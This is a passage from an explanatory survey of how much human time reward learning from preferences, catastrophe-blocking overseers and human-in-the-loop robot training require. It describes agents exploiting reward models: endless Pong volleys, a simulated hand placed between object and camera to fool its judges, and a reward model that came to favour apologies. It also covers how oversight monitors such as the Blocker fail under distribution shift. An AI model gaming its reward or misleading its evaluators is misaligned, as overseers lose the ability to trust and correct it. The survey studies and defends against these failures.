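| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| Moving forward on one leg, by a two-legged robot | 800 | Success |
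| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Success for much of the time, though changes of background confused the agent |

The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds, and Christiano and colleagues reported between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment. At that pace, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes. The 5-hour figure looks a little low for Atari, since 5,500 answers would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour, which would bring the total to 7.3 hours. The Atari contractors also had to play each game for five minutes first and sometimes had to wait for new clips.

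People saw very little of what the agents did. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips amount to 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues put the share at less than 1%, while *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts it at around 0.1%.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. They concluded that asking fewer questions would bring diminishing returns, since labour already cost about as much as computing. This holds only if the labellers need no special skill. Leike and colleagues, however, wrote that the method would need fewer comparisons before it could work on real-world problems.

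OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares teaching the backflip through human feedback with writing a reward function by hand. The 900 answers took less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended partly on height. The robot trained with that function also learned to flip, but less elegantly. The comparison covers only one behaviour, and experts both gave the answers and wrote the reward function.

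### People and simulated teachers

Christiano and colleagues repeated the standard tasks with a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human answers worked as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Possible reasons for the shortfall include mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and contractors labelling in bursts, which concentrated their answers on a few stages of the agent's learning.

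The worst result was on Qbert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

People did better than the simulated teacher on two tasks. In Ant, which used a simulated four-legged robot, contractors were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn to move. The true reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, the other task, an agent that explores at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it rarely earns any points. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could start learning much earlier. Each task had only one run with human labels, so chance may explain some of these differences.

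Rewarding progress can also backfire. Ibarz and colleagues tested nine Atari games with a different learning algorithm. In Pong and Breakout, their contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game, the contractors penalized the agent for dying, which doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. Errors at this rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

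A simulated teacher is a good substitute for a person only if its reward function matches what people want. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, tested this for a drone that had to fly continuous vertical loops. One of the researchers wrote a reward function for the manoeuvre and later compared 1,000 pairs of 1.25-second clips by eye. Excluding ties, the function's ranking matched the researcher's choice in only 60.7% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The researchers attribute the gap to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are hard to put into a formula. Because only one person judged the clips, some of the gap could also come from inconsistency in that person's choices.

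The human-trained policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds for each pair shown. Computing presumably took much of that time, but a teacher who had to stay nearby would have been occupied for all of it.

### Clip length, uncertain pairs and early labels

Christiano and colleagues changed one part of their system at a time to see which parts mattered, mostly using simulated labels. Several of the results are relevant to human effort.

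On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips, and would have required significantly more comparisons to achieve the same results. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond a certain length their answering time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest clip in that proportional range. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as some earlier systems that had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task, but used less than ten times as much human time.

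Choosing informative questions proved harder. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten candidate pairs for each question they planned to ask, and kept the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues also found no improvement over random choice, and dropped the method because it slowed the reward model's updates. Researchers returned to this problem in later attempts to cut the number of comparisons, such as PEBBLE.

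Merk and colleagues found another use for disagreement between models. They replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(first) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ is a clip's average predicted reward across several models, σ measures how much the models disagree, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For average rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives 92% if both σ's are 0.5, but only 64% if they are 2. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the models disagree. With 1,000 simulated labels, agents trained in this way reached 88.4% of the score of agents trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied widely.

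Christiano and colleagues also tested exact scores for each clip in place of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither method was consistently better on Atari. The scores came from the true reward function, so human inconsistency cannot explain the difference on the robot tasks. The researchers think the rewards varied too much in size for the model to predict them easily. Comparisons avoid that problem but lose information about size. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a teacher gives the same answer whether the two clips' rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100.

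The most important test concerned when to collect the labels. Normally, the researchers gathered a quarter of the robot labels and about 500 of the 5,500 Atari labels before training began. They collected the rest at a falling rate as the agent learned. On Atari, the rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. When they collected all the labels at the start, the agents did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless volleys.

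A teacher therefore has to keep answering questions as training proceeds. An Atari run took about a day, with a few hours of labelling spread across it. Ibarz and colleagues had contractors label new clips roughly every six hours.

### How an agent exploits a reward model

The Pong volleys are an example of an agent exploiting errors in its reward model, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. Suppose the cleaning robot's teacher compares clips only while the robot is still wandering around the room, and always prefers the clip in which it gets closer to the dock. A reward model that scores closeness would predict every answer correctly, but the robot could keep collecting reward by circling just outside the dock. The old labels cannot reveal this error because none of the old clips shows circling, so the teacher would need to compare a clip of circling with one of docking.

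This is distribution shift with the added difficulty that training pushes the agent towards the model's mistakes. The agent avoids behaviours the model underrates, which has little effect, but it repeats those the model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a model that predicts existing labels well may still be unreliable in the situations the optimised policy tends to reach.

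Ibarz and colleagues tested this directly by taking reward models from successful runs, no longer updating them, and using them to train new agents from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents trained with a model that was still learning, even though a fully trained model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed.

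The same loopholes did not last when the teacher kept labelling new clips. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, the teacher judged it worse, and the model learned to score it lower. Performance still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but the researchers saw exploits persist only when they had stopped the feedback.

More human feedback cannot correct an error that the people giving it fail to see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The people judging the clips thought it had grasped the object, so more of their answers would only have reinforced the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

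Comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time, so Ibarz and colleagues also looked for ways to use that time more efficiently. They first trained the agent to imitate demonstrations, using 12 to 84 minutes of recorded expert play per game. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because neither clip in a pair was likely to show anything worth rewarding. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly.

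### What later work adds

Most later research on over-optimisation concerns language models, whose reward models score written answers instead of clips. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) note that researchers had often seen the effect but not measured it carefully, because human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model as a simulated teacher, trained other reward models on its judgements, and used the gold model to score policies trained on those other models.

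The gold score first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. Researchers measure this distance by the KL divergence, which reflects how much the probabilities of the policy's answers have changed. A common precaution is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, this penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. The experiments also varied the number of comparisons but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, produced no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help a designer decide how many labels to buy.

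*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examined how much repeated labelling helps. In each of four rounds, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, a simulated teacher compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

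They found that training on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had kept only the latest 3,000 labels on Atari so that new ones would carry enough weight. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also safer than continuing with the previous round's policy, because a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model rarely recovered. The extra rounds therefore required more labels and more computing.

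Other researchers have tried to keep the reward model up to date without collecting new human labels each time. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the model on the old labels but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't help with a new behaviour that never appears in the old data.

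In an experiment in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so the policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, which differ when the policy is exploiting an error. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes using self-supervised learning to update the reward model on groups of the policy's latest answers. These methods may keep each label useful for longer, but they cannot supply a human opinion about something nobody has judged.

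### Comparing behaviours on named qualities

Teachers can find it difficult to judge which of two attempts is better overall. Suppose one robot serves toast with its gripper instead of a spatula, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Teachers may disagree about which is better, and their answers don't include their reasons. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), teachers compared two attempts separately on qualities such as speed, hygiene and smoothness. In the toast task, the teachers named the qualities themselves, using 41 different labels. For the other three real-robot tasks, the researchers listed the qualities in advance.

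The reward model applies the Bradley-Terry formula separately to each quality. It receives a video of an attempt and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", and learns to give a higher score to the attempt the teacher preferred on that quality. Because the qualities are described in words, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing.

The policy then learns to reproduce recorded attempts, good and bad, each labelled with its scores. When the robot runs, the user requests high scores for the desired qualities, and the policy produces behaviour to match. It can therefore combine qualities that never occurred together in the recordings. In the demonstrations for one simulated task, the robot placed a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right. The trained policy placed it on the right peg in about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for a policy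 trained on a similar number of overall comparisons.

Torne and colleagues tested each method 20 times on each real-robot task:

| Task | Comparisons on several qualities | Overall comparisons, with a similar number of labels | Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
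| Putting a cube into the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average success | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favours the new method because the other policies could not be told which bowl to use. Without that task, the averages are 73%, 39% and 40%, still a large difference.

Teachers saved time, but less than the number of labels suggests. For the toast task, 295 pairs of videos yielded 1,477 labels, or about five per pair. Because teachers watched each pair only once, they gave labels on average about 1.85 times as fast as with overall comparisons, so each pair must have taken about 2.7 times as long as an overall comparison. If that average holds for the toast task, its 295 pairs took as much time as roughly 800 overall comparisons. Even the policy trained on 1,492 overall comparisons served the toast successfully only 10% of the time.

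The label counts leave out other human work, including 148 demonstrations for the toast task. But the method makes good use of teachers' rising standards, which caused contradictory feedback in the dog-training experiment. As the robot got better at folding shorts, teachers paid less attention to whether each fold had happened and more to wrinkles and alignment. They labeled these as separate qualities, so the new labels did not contradict the earlier ones. The policy accepts only a fixed list of qualities, so if a teacher thinks of a new one, the researchers must retrain it.

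## Blocking dangerous actions: human overseers in three Atari games

The contractors who compared Atari clips saw less than 1% of what the agents did, and in most games a few wrong answers did little harm. Such sampling is useless when even one mistake is unacceptable, because someone then has to check every action before the agent takes it. Saunders and colleagues tested this kind of oversight on three Atari games and estimated how much human effort it would take on harder ones.

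The researchers call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a learner may drive too slowly but must not hit anybody. The researchers gave the agent no formal definition of the forbidden actions, so the overseer's decisions served as the definition.

### From a human overseer to an automatic one

At every step, the overseer sees the current screen and the action the agent proposes. Acceptable actions go through to the game. If an action would be catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The safe action only has to avert the danger, whereas robot operators who intervene often also show the robot a better way to do the task.

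The program stores every situation and proposed action, along with whether the overseer blocked it. Saunders and colleagues slowed the play down so that a person could keep up, and after 4.5 hours they trained a neural network called the Blocker to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, which ran at full speed. Two of the researchers were the overseers.

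The Blocker scores how dangerous each action looks and stops any action that scores above a threshold. Stopping a safe action only slows learning, while letting a catastrophic one through is the failure the Blocker is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a very low threshold, which stops many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

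The Blocker has to be extremely reliable. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 catastrophic actions during training. A Blocker that catches 99% of them lets 100 through. To have a 90% chance of letting none through, it can miss only about one attempt in 95,000.

### Results in the three games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one kind of event in each game to count as a catastrophe. Without human oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games.

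| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The Blocker for Pong also worked on agents that were not used to train it. One of these had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped its every attempt. For a danger this simple, people only have to do the labelling once, however many agents the researchers try afterwards.

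Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in more varied ways. With an early version of the Blocker, the death rate was very low at first. After 16 million frames, the agent reached situations that the Blocker misclassified, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. This is another case of distribution shift, since all the labels came from the first few hours of play.

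The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. Even the lower rate amounts to 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

### Why penalties alone did not work

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that, after the human phase, were penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. Catastrophes became much rarer, but their rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the three games. These agents also learned more slowly than the blocked ones and scored lower.

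In Pong, the researchers traced the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that stays out of the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties, so its new data no longer shows that the zone is dangerous, and it has to cause another catastrophe to relearn this.

To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. They tried switching off its learning and also making it always take its most probable action instead of choosing partly at random.

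| How the agent chooses | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept changing, between one in a billion and three in ten. Switching off learning would stop these changes but would also prevent the agent from improving, so the practical answer is to leave the Blocker in place permanently.

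### The cost of waiting for rare events

Saunders and colleagues count every step the overseer watches as a label, which gives

total time = time per label × number of steps watched

The researchers assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per step. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe might be walking off a ledge, they estimate that an agent could take 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.1 seconds each, that is 10 million seconds, or about 2,800 hours. Somebody working 40 hours a week would need about 70 weeks, which fits the researchers' estimate of at least a year.

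A second version of the formula shows where the time goes:

total time = time per label × steps per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed

In Pong, the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. One step in 166 was catastrophic, so the overseer had to judge nearly 20,000 steps to collect them. At 0.8 seconds per label, this took 4.4 hours.

Even this took little human time, because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one step in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. Overseeing a careful agent therefore takes more human time than overseeing a clumsy one, even though the Blocker has the same thing to learn.

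Dangers that appear late in a task take a lot of human labour to block, for a similar reason. All three catastrophes in the experiment could happen at the start of the game. Waiting for the agent to reach the second level of Road Runner would have increased the labour by orders of magnitude.

The researchers suggest several ways to reduce the human effort. A Blocker that learned from fewer examples would reduce the number of catastrophes needed. An overseer who explained why an action was catastrophic might do the same, though explaining takes longer. An agent that sought out danger early would reduce the number of steps per catastrophe. An agent that learned faster could help or hurt, because it would meet new dangers sooner but also learn to avoid them sooner, leaving fewer examples.

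The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger and return when it is about to enter a new room. This is safe only if the program that calls the overseer back detects every new danger. If the task can be paused, the program could instead block any unfamiliar action and save it for the overseer to judge later.

### Starting near the danger

*Look Before You Leap* applied some of these suggestions in simulation. It made dangerous examples more common by sometimes starting the agent next to the obstacle it had to avoid, and by hiding the collision penalty during the human phase so that the agent would not quickly learn to keep away.

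The human phase took three to five hours, about as long as in the Atari experiment. But at the Pong overseer's pace, the 108,000 judgments in a three-hour phase would have taken 24 hours, so much of the time saved came from the judgments being very easy to make. The researchers did not measure how long the work would have taken without the special starting positions, so it is unknown how much time those positions saved. Someone must also know where the danger is and let the agent run into it, which is harmless only in a simulator.

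The 2021 method also looks further ahead. Before each action, a learned model of the environment predicts the next several steps. If the Blocker finds a catastrophe among them, a planner chooses a different action. This is important when the agent cannot escape at the last moment, although in the Atari games it could. In one task, blocking single actions protected a sliding puck that could stop in one step, but not one that needed about 12 steps to brake from full speed. Looking ahead almost eliminated catastrophes for both pucks and made them less frequent in the harder tasks, with a robot arm and a four-legged robot.

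### Judging imagined accidents

A learned model can also spare the overseer from watching the training. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. A neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions. The program then generated clips of imagined behaviour, including some with especially high or low predicted reward, and a contractor spent only 10 hours drawing curves to show how good each moment was.

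Even in its best case, a standard agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The new method reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining falls were all mistakes contractors made as they explored. But the agent it produced ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

The total of 170 hours is nearly 40 times as long as the human phase in the Atari experiment, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Rare events add less to the human effort here because the program can simulate a fall whenever it needs one. Many people can share the exploring, but they must be able to do it safely, which few could in a helicopter. The method works best when there are visible signs of danger beforehand. Rahtz and colleagues' example of a harder case is a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone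 floor, where nothing looks wrong until the cup slips. They describe the contractors' work as extremely monotonous.

### Calling the overseer only when needed

Other researchers have studied whether the agent can decide for itself when it needs a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analysed an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They calculate the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying its chances at each step, so small risks build up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

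They proved that, in general, an agent either keeps querying the mentor at a rate that never fades or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. The agent can gradually stop asking only under extra assumptions. One is that advice carries over between similar situations:

added risk from reusing advice ≤ L × distance between the two situations

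If L is 0.01 and the distance is 0.1, reusing the advice adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under these conditions, an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total reward lost over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, after 100 million steps the bound on the average loss per step falls to 1% of its starting value when n is 1, but only to 43% when n is 10.

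It is also hard to tell when an agent needs help. A common method is to have the agent ask when it is uncertain. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) found that a simulated driving agent using this method didn't ask for help when a car ahead turned suddenly, but did ask on a curve it could already handle. They instead trained a model to predict when a person would intervene, using an initial period in which the person watched everything. This improved both learning efficiency and the human effort spent on take-overs by 40% over an earlier method based on uncertainty. The model could still miss a danger that never came up in the initial period.

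If robots can call for help, a few people can supervise many of them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots sharing a small pool of human supervisors. The best method of assigning supervisors to robots achieved up to 8.8 times the "return on human effort" of the alternatives.

However, overseers may still have to keep watching even when they intervene less. In *UniIntervene++*, automated helpers reduced the share of training steps under human control from 54% to 0.77% across five real-robot tasks, but a person remained available to override the robot for safety. In a 100-minute run, 0.77% is about 46 seconds of human control, while watching the robot could take all 100 minutes. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this need for constant watching a "human bottleneck", because tiredness and cost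 limit how long training can last. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that total oversight can grow even as takeovers decline, since people still have to audit results and maintain the automatic checkers. It recommends reporting these kinds of work separately.

AI companies have had the same problem training language models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer and added a classifier to monitor them. It already used automated monitors to find flawed environments, but people had to judge each flag, and by spring problems were arriving faster than the company could fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

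## Taking over the controls: robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections

People who train real robots often take over the controls instead of blocking actions as the Atari overseers did. The best-known system of this kind, HIL-SERL, has trained robot arms to fit memory cards into motherboards, assemble a shelf and whip a block out of a Jenga tower, usually in one to two and a half hours per task. Training starts from demonstrations, which would not have been enough on their own.

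### Why demonstrations fall short

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each recorded situation. Suppose a teacher steers the cleaning robot around the rug twenty times, always keeping it on bare floor. If the robot later drifts and catches a wheel on the rug's edge, it has no example of how to get off. Its next move is therefore unreliable and may take it even further from the situations the teacher recorded.

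Errors therefore grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose a robot arm makes ten decisions per second, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each one. If a mistake leaves the arm lost for the rest of the attempt, it spends on average about 5 steps lost in a ten-second task and about 19 in a twenty-second task. If it recovers after one step, the averages are only 0.1 and 0.2.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation):

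1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the teacher give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to the demonstrations, retrain the policy and repeat.

The data now includes the robot's own mistakes and how to recover from them. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports that such interactive methods reduce the growth of errors from quadratic to linear.

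DAgger is awkward for human teachers because they have to name the right action without being in control. A driver, for example, would struggle to say how far to turn the steering wheel without feeling the car respond. HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version from 2019, lets the teacher watch the robot, take over when it gets into trouble and hand back control afterwards. The policy learns to imitate these corrections. The teacher gives fewer labels but has to keep watching, and the policy copies any clumsiness in the corrections.

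### How HIL-SERL works

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, kept the takeovers but replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. For most tasks, training has four parts:

1. The operator steers the robot through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that senses movement in three dimensions, and presses a button to mark success. In about five minutes this typically yields 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A neural network learns to tell them apart, generally with over 95% accuracy, and then supplies the reward: 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
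2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches, taking over when it gets stuck or heads for a state from which it cannot recover.
4. Meanwhile, a learning program updates the policy. It draws half of each batch of data from a store of human actions and half from a store of everything that happened during practice.

Takeovers go into both stores, so human actions always make up at least half of each batch. This keeps the robot's early failures from swamping the demonstrations. The robot practised the memory card task for 32,000 steps. If the human store held 2,000 steps, the program would draw each of them 16 times as often as a step from the practice store.

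The program estimates the value Q of human actions in the same way as for any other action, rather than trying to copy them, so the policy can choose something better. Discounting also favours speed. For the memory card, the discount factor was 0.97 per step, with ten steps per second. At the start of an attempt, success after 8.3 seconds (the imitation policy's average) is worth 0.97⁸³ = 0.08, while success after 4.8 seconds (HIL-SERL's average) is worth 0.97⁴⁸ = 0.23.

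Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the program overestimate values. If a person rescues a bad attempt, the reward at the end also raises the estimated value of the mistakes made before the rescue.

### Results against imitation

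Luo and colleagues trained policies for 12 skills, and each policy succeeded in all 100 of its tests. The table shows eight of the skills.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
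| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Mounting the top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Threading a timing belt onto pulleys | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not reported | not reported |

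The timing belt took far longer than the advertised range of 1 to 2.5 hours. Across all 12 skills, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time. Its successful policies were also slower, averaging 9.6 seconds compared with 5.4 seconds for reinforcement learning.

For ten of the skills, the researchers trained the imitation policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and roughly the same number of takeovers, so the comparison is a fair test of how well each method uses human help. In Jenga and flipping an object in a pan, the motion is too fast for useful takeovers, so they used behaviour cloning with 50 and 200 demonstrations. Without these two tasks, the imitation average rises only to 54%.

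Luo and colleagues also removed the takeovers and increased the number of demonstrations to 200. The success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot learned none of the three tasks. Takeovers therefore seem most valuable when the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees and feels.

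Reinforcement learning also let the robot practise variations on the human examples. In the memory card task, its paths gradually formed a funnel that led from many starting points to the slot, while HG-DAgger's paths stayed more scattered. The starting positions varied by only a few centimetres in most tasks, though, and the researchers did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings.

### Counting the operator's whole time

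The operator intervened often at first, sometimes for long stretches. Later, short corrections were enough, and the share of steps under human control fell to zero. With HG-DAgger, this share did not consistently fall. Luo and colleagues conclude that their method performs better and needs less human supervision, but this share reflects only the time spent steering.

Training the 12 skills took 23.75 hours in total. Preparation added comparatively little, since the success examples took about five minutes per task and twenty ten-second demonstrations would take just over three minutes, plus resets. During training, however, an operator had to be ready to take over even when the robot needed no help. The robot moved for only part of that time. In the memory card task, its 32,000 steps amount to 53 minutes of a 90-minute session, and resets, pauses and computing took up the rest.

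In five of the tasks, which account for 13 of the 23.75 hours, a person also had to reset the scene by hand. An attempt at the timing belt task could last at most 200 steps, so its 108,000 steps must have required at least 540 attempts, each followed by a reset. In the Jenga task, 10,000 steps correspond to about 500 two-second attempts, and a person judged the result and restored the tower after each one. This task had no takeovers, so counting interventions would put its human effort at zero.

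### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

Later researchers have used HIL-SERL as a baseline. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discards unhelpful data to get more out of each correction. It estimates how much each recorded step would change the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. It skips steps with an unusually large estimated effect, because a policy that loses its randomness too early stops exploring. It also skips steps with almost no estimated effect. Together, these make up about 15% of each batch.

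Deng and colleagues report 9.3% fewer human interventions over ten tasks, a figure that appears to be in percentage points. On the six tasks that one of their robots performed, human control fell from 59.4% of steps to 50.0%, a relative reduction of about 16%, while success rose from 66.7% to 84.2%. Most of the discarded steps came from human interventions, so a good part of the steering did little to help the policy.

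HIL-SERL did much worse in *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On five tasks, including pushing a block into position and routing a cable, its success rates were 16.7%, 1.7%, 6.7%, 0% and 0%. HG-DAgger did better on every task, reaching 86.7% on the block. All the methods had the same 20 demonstrations and update schedule. The paper's new method, which uses successful human actions to keep the program from undervaluing similar ones, reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes. Training was short, so HIL-SERL may have needed more time.

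Evidence from *Q-OIL* fits this explanation. With real people supervising simulated robots, HIL-SERL failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on another. In the original experiments, the tasks with takeovers had needed between 18,000 and 108,000 steps. Imitation can produce a passable policy quickly, but reinforcement learning needs more practice to surpass it.

| Experiments | Average success of HIL-SERL | Conditions |
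|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 100% on 12 skills | 1 to 6 hours of training per skill |
| Liu et al. | 100% on 6 tasks | 6 to 70 minutes, with no variation in the starting position |
| *UniIntervene++* | 84% on 5 tasks | Operator in control for 54% of steps |
| Deng and colleagues | 67% on 6 tasks | Operator in control for 59% of steps |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5% on 5 tasks | Short training |

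The original success rate is therefore reproducible, but not under all conditions. The four later groups were all promoting rival methods, so they had less reason to make HIL-SERL perform as well as it could. The teams behind *E2HiL* and *UniIntervene++* also share several members.

### How good are the corrections?

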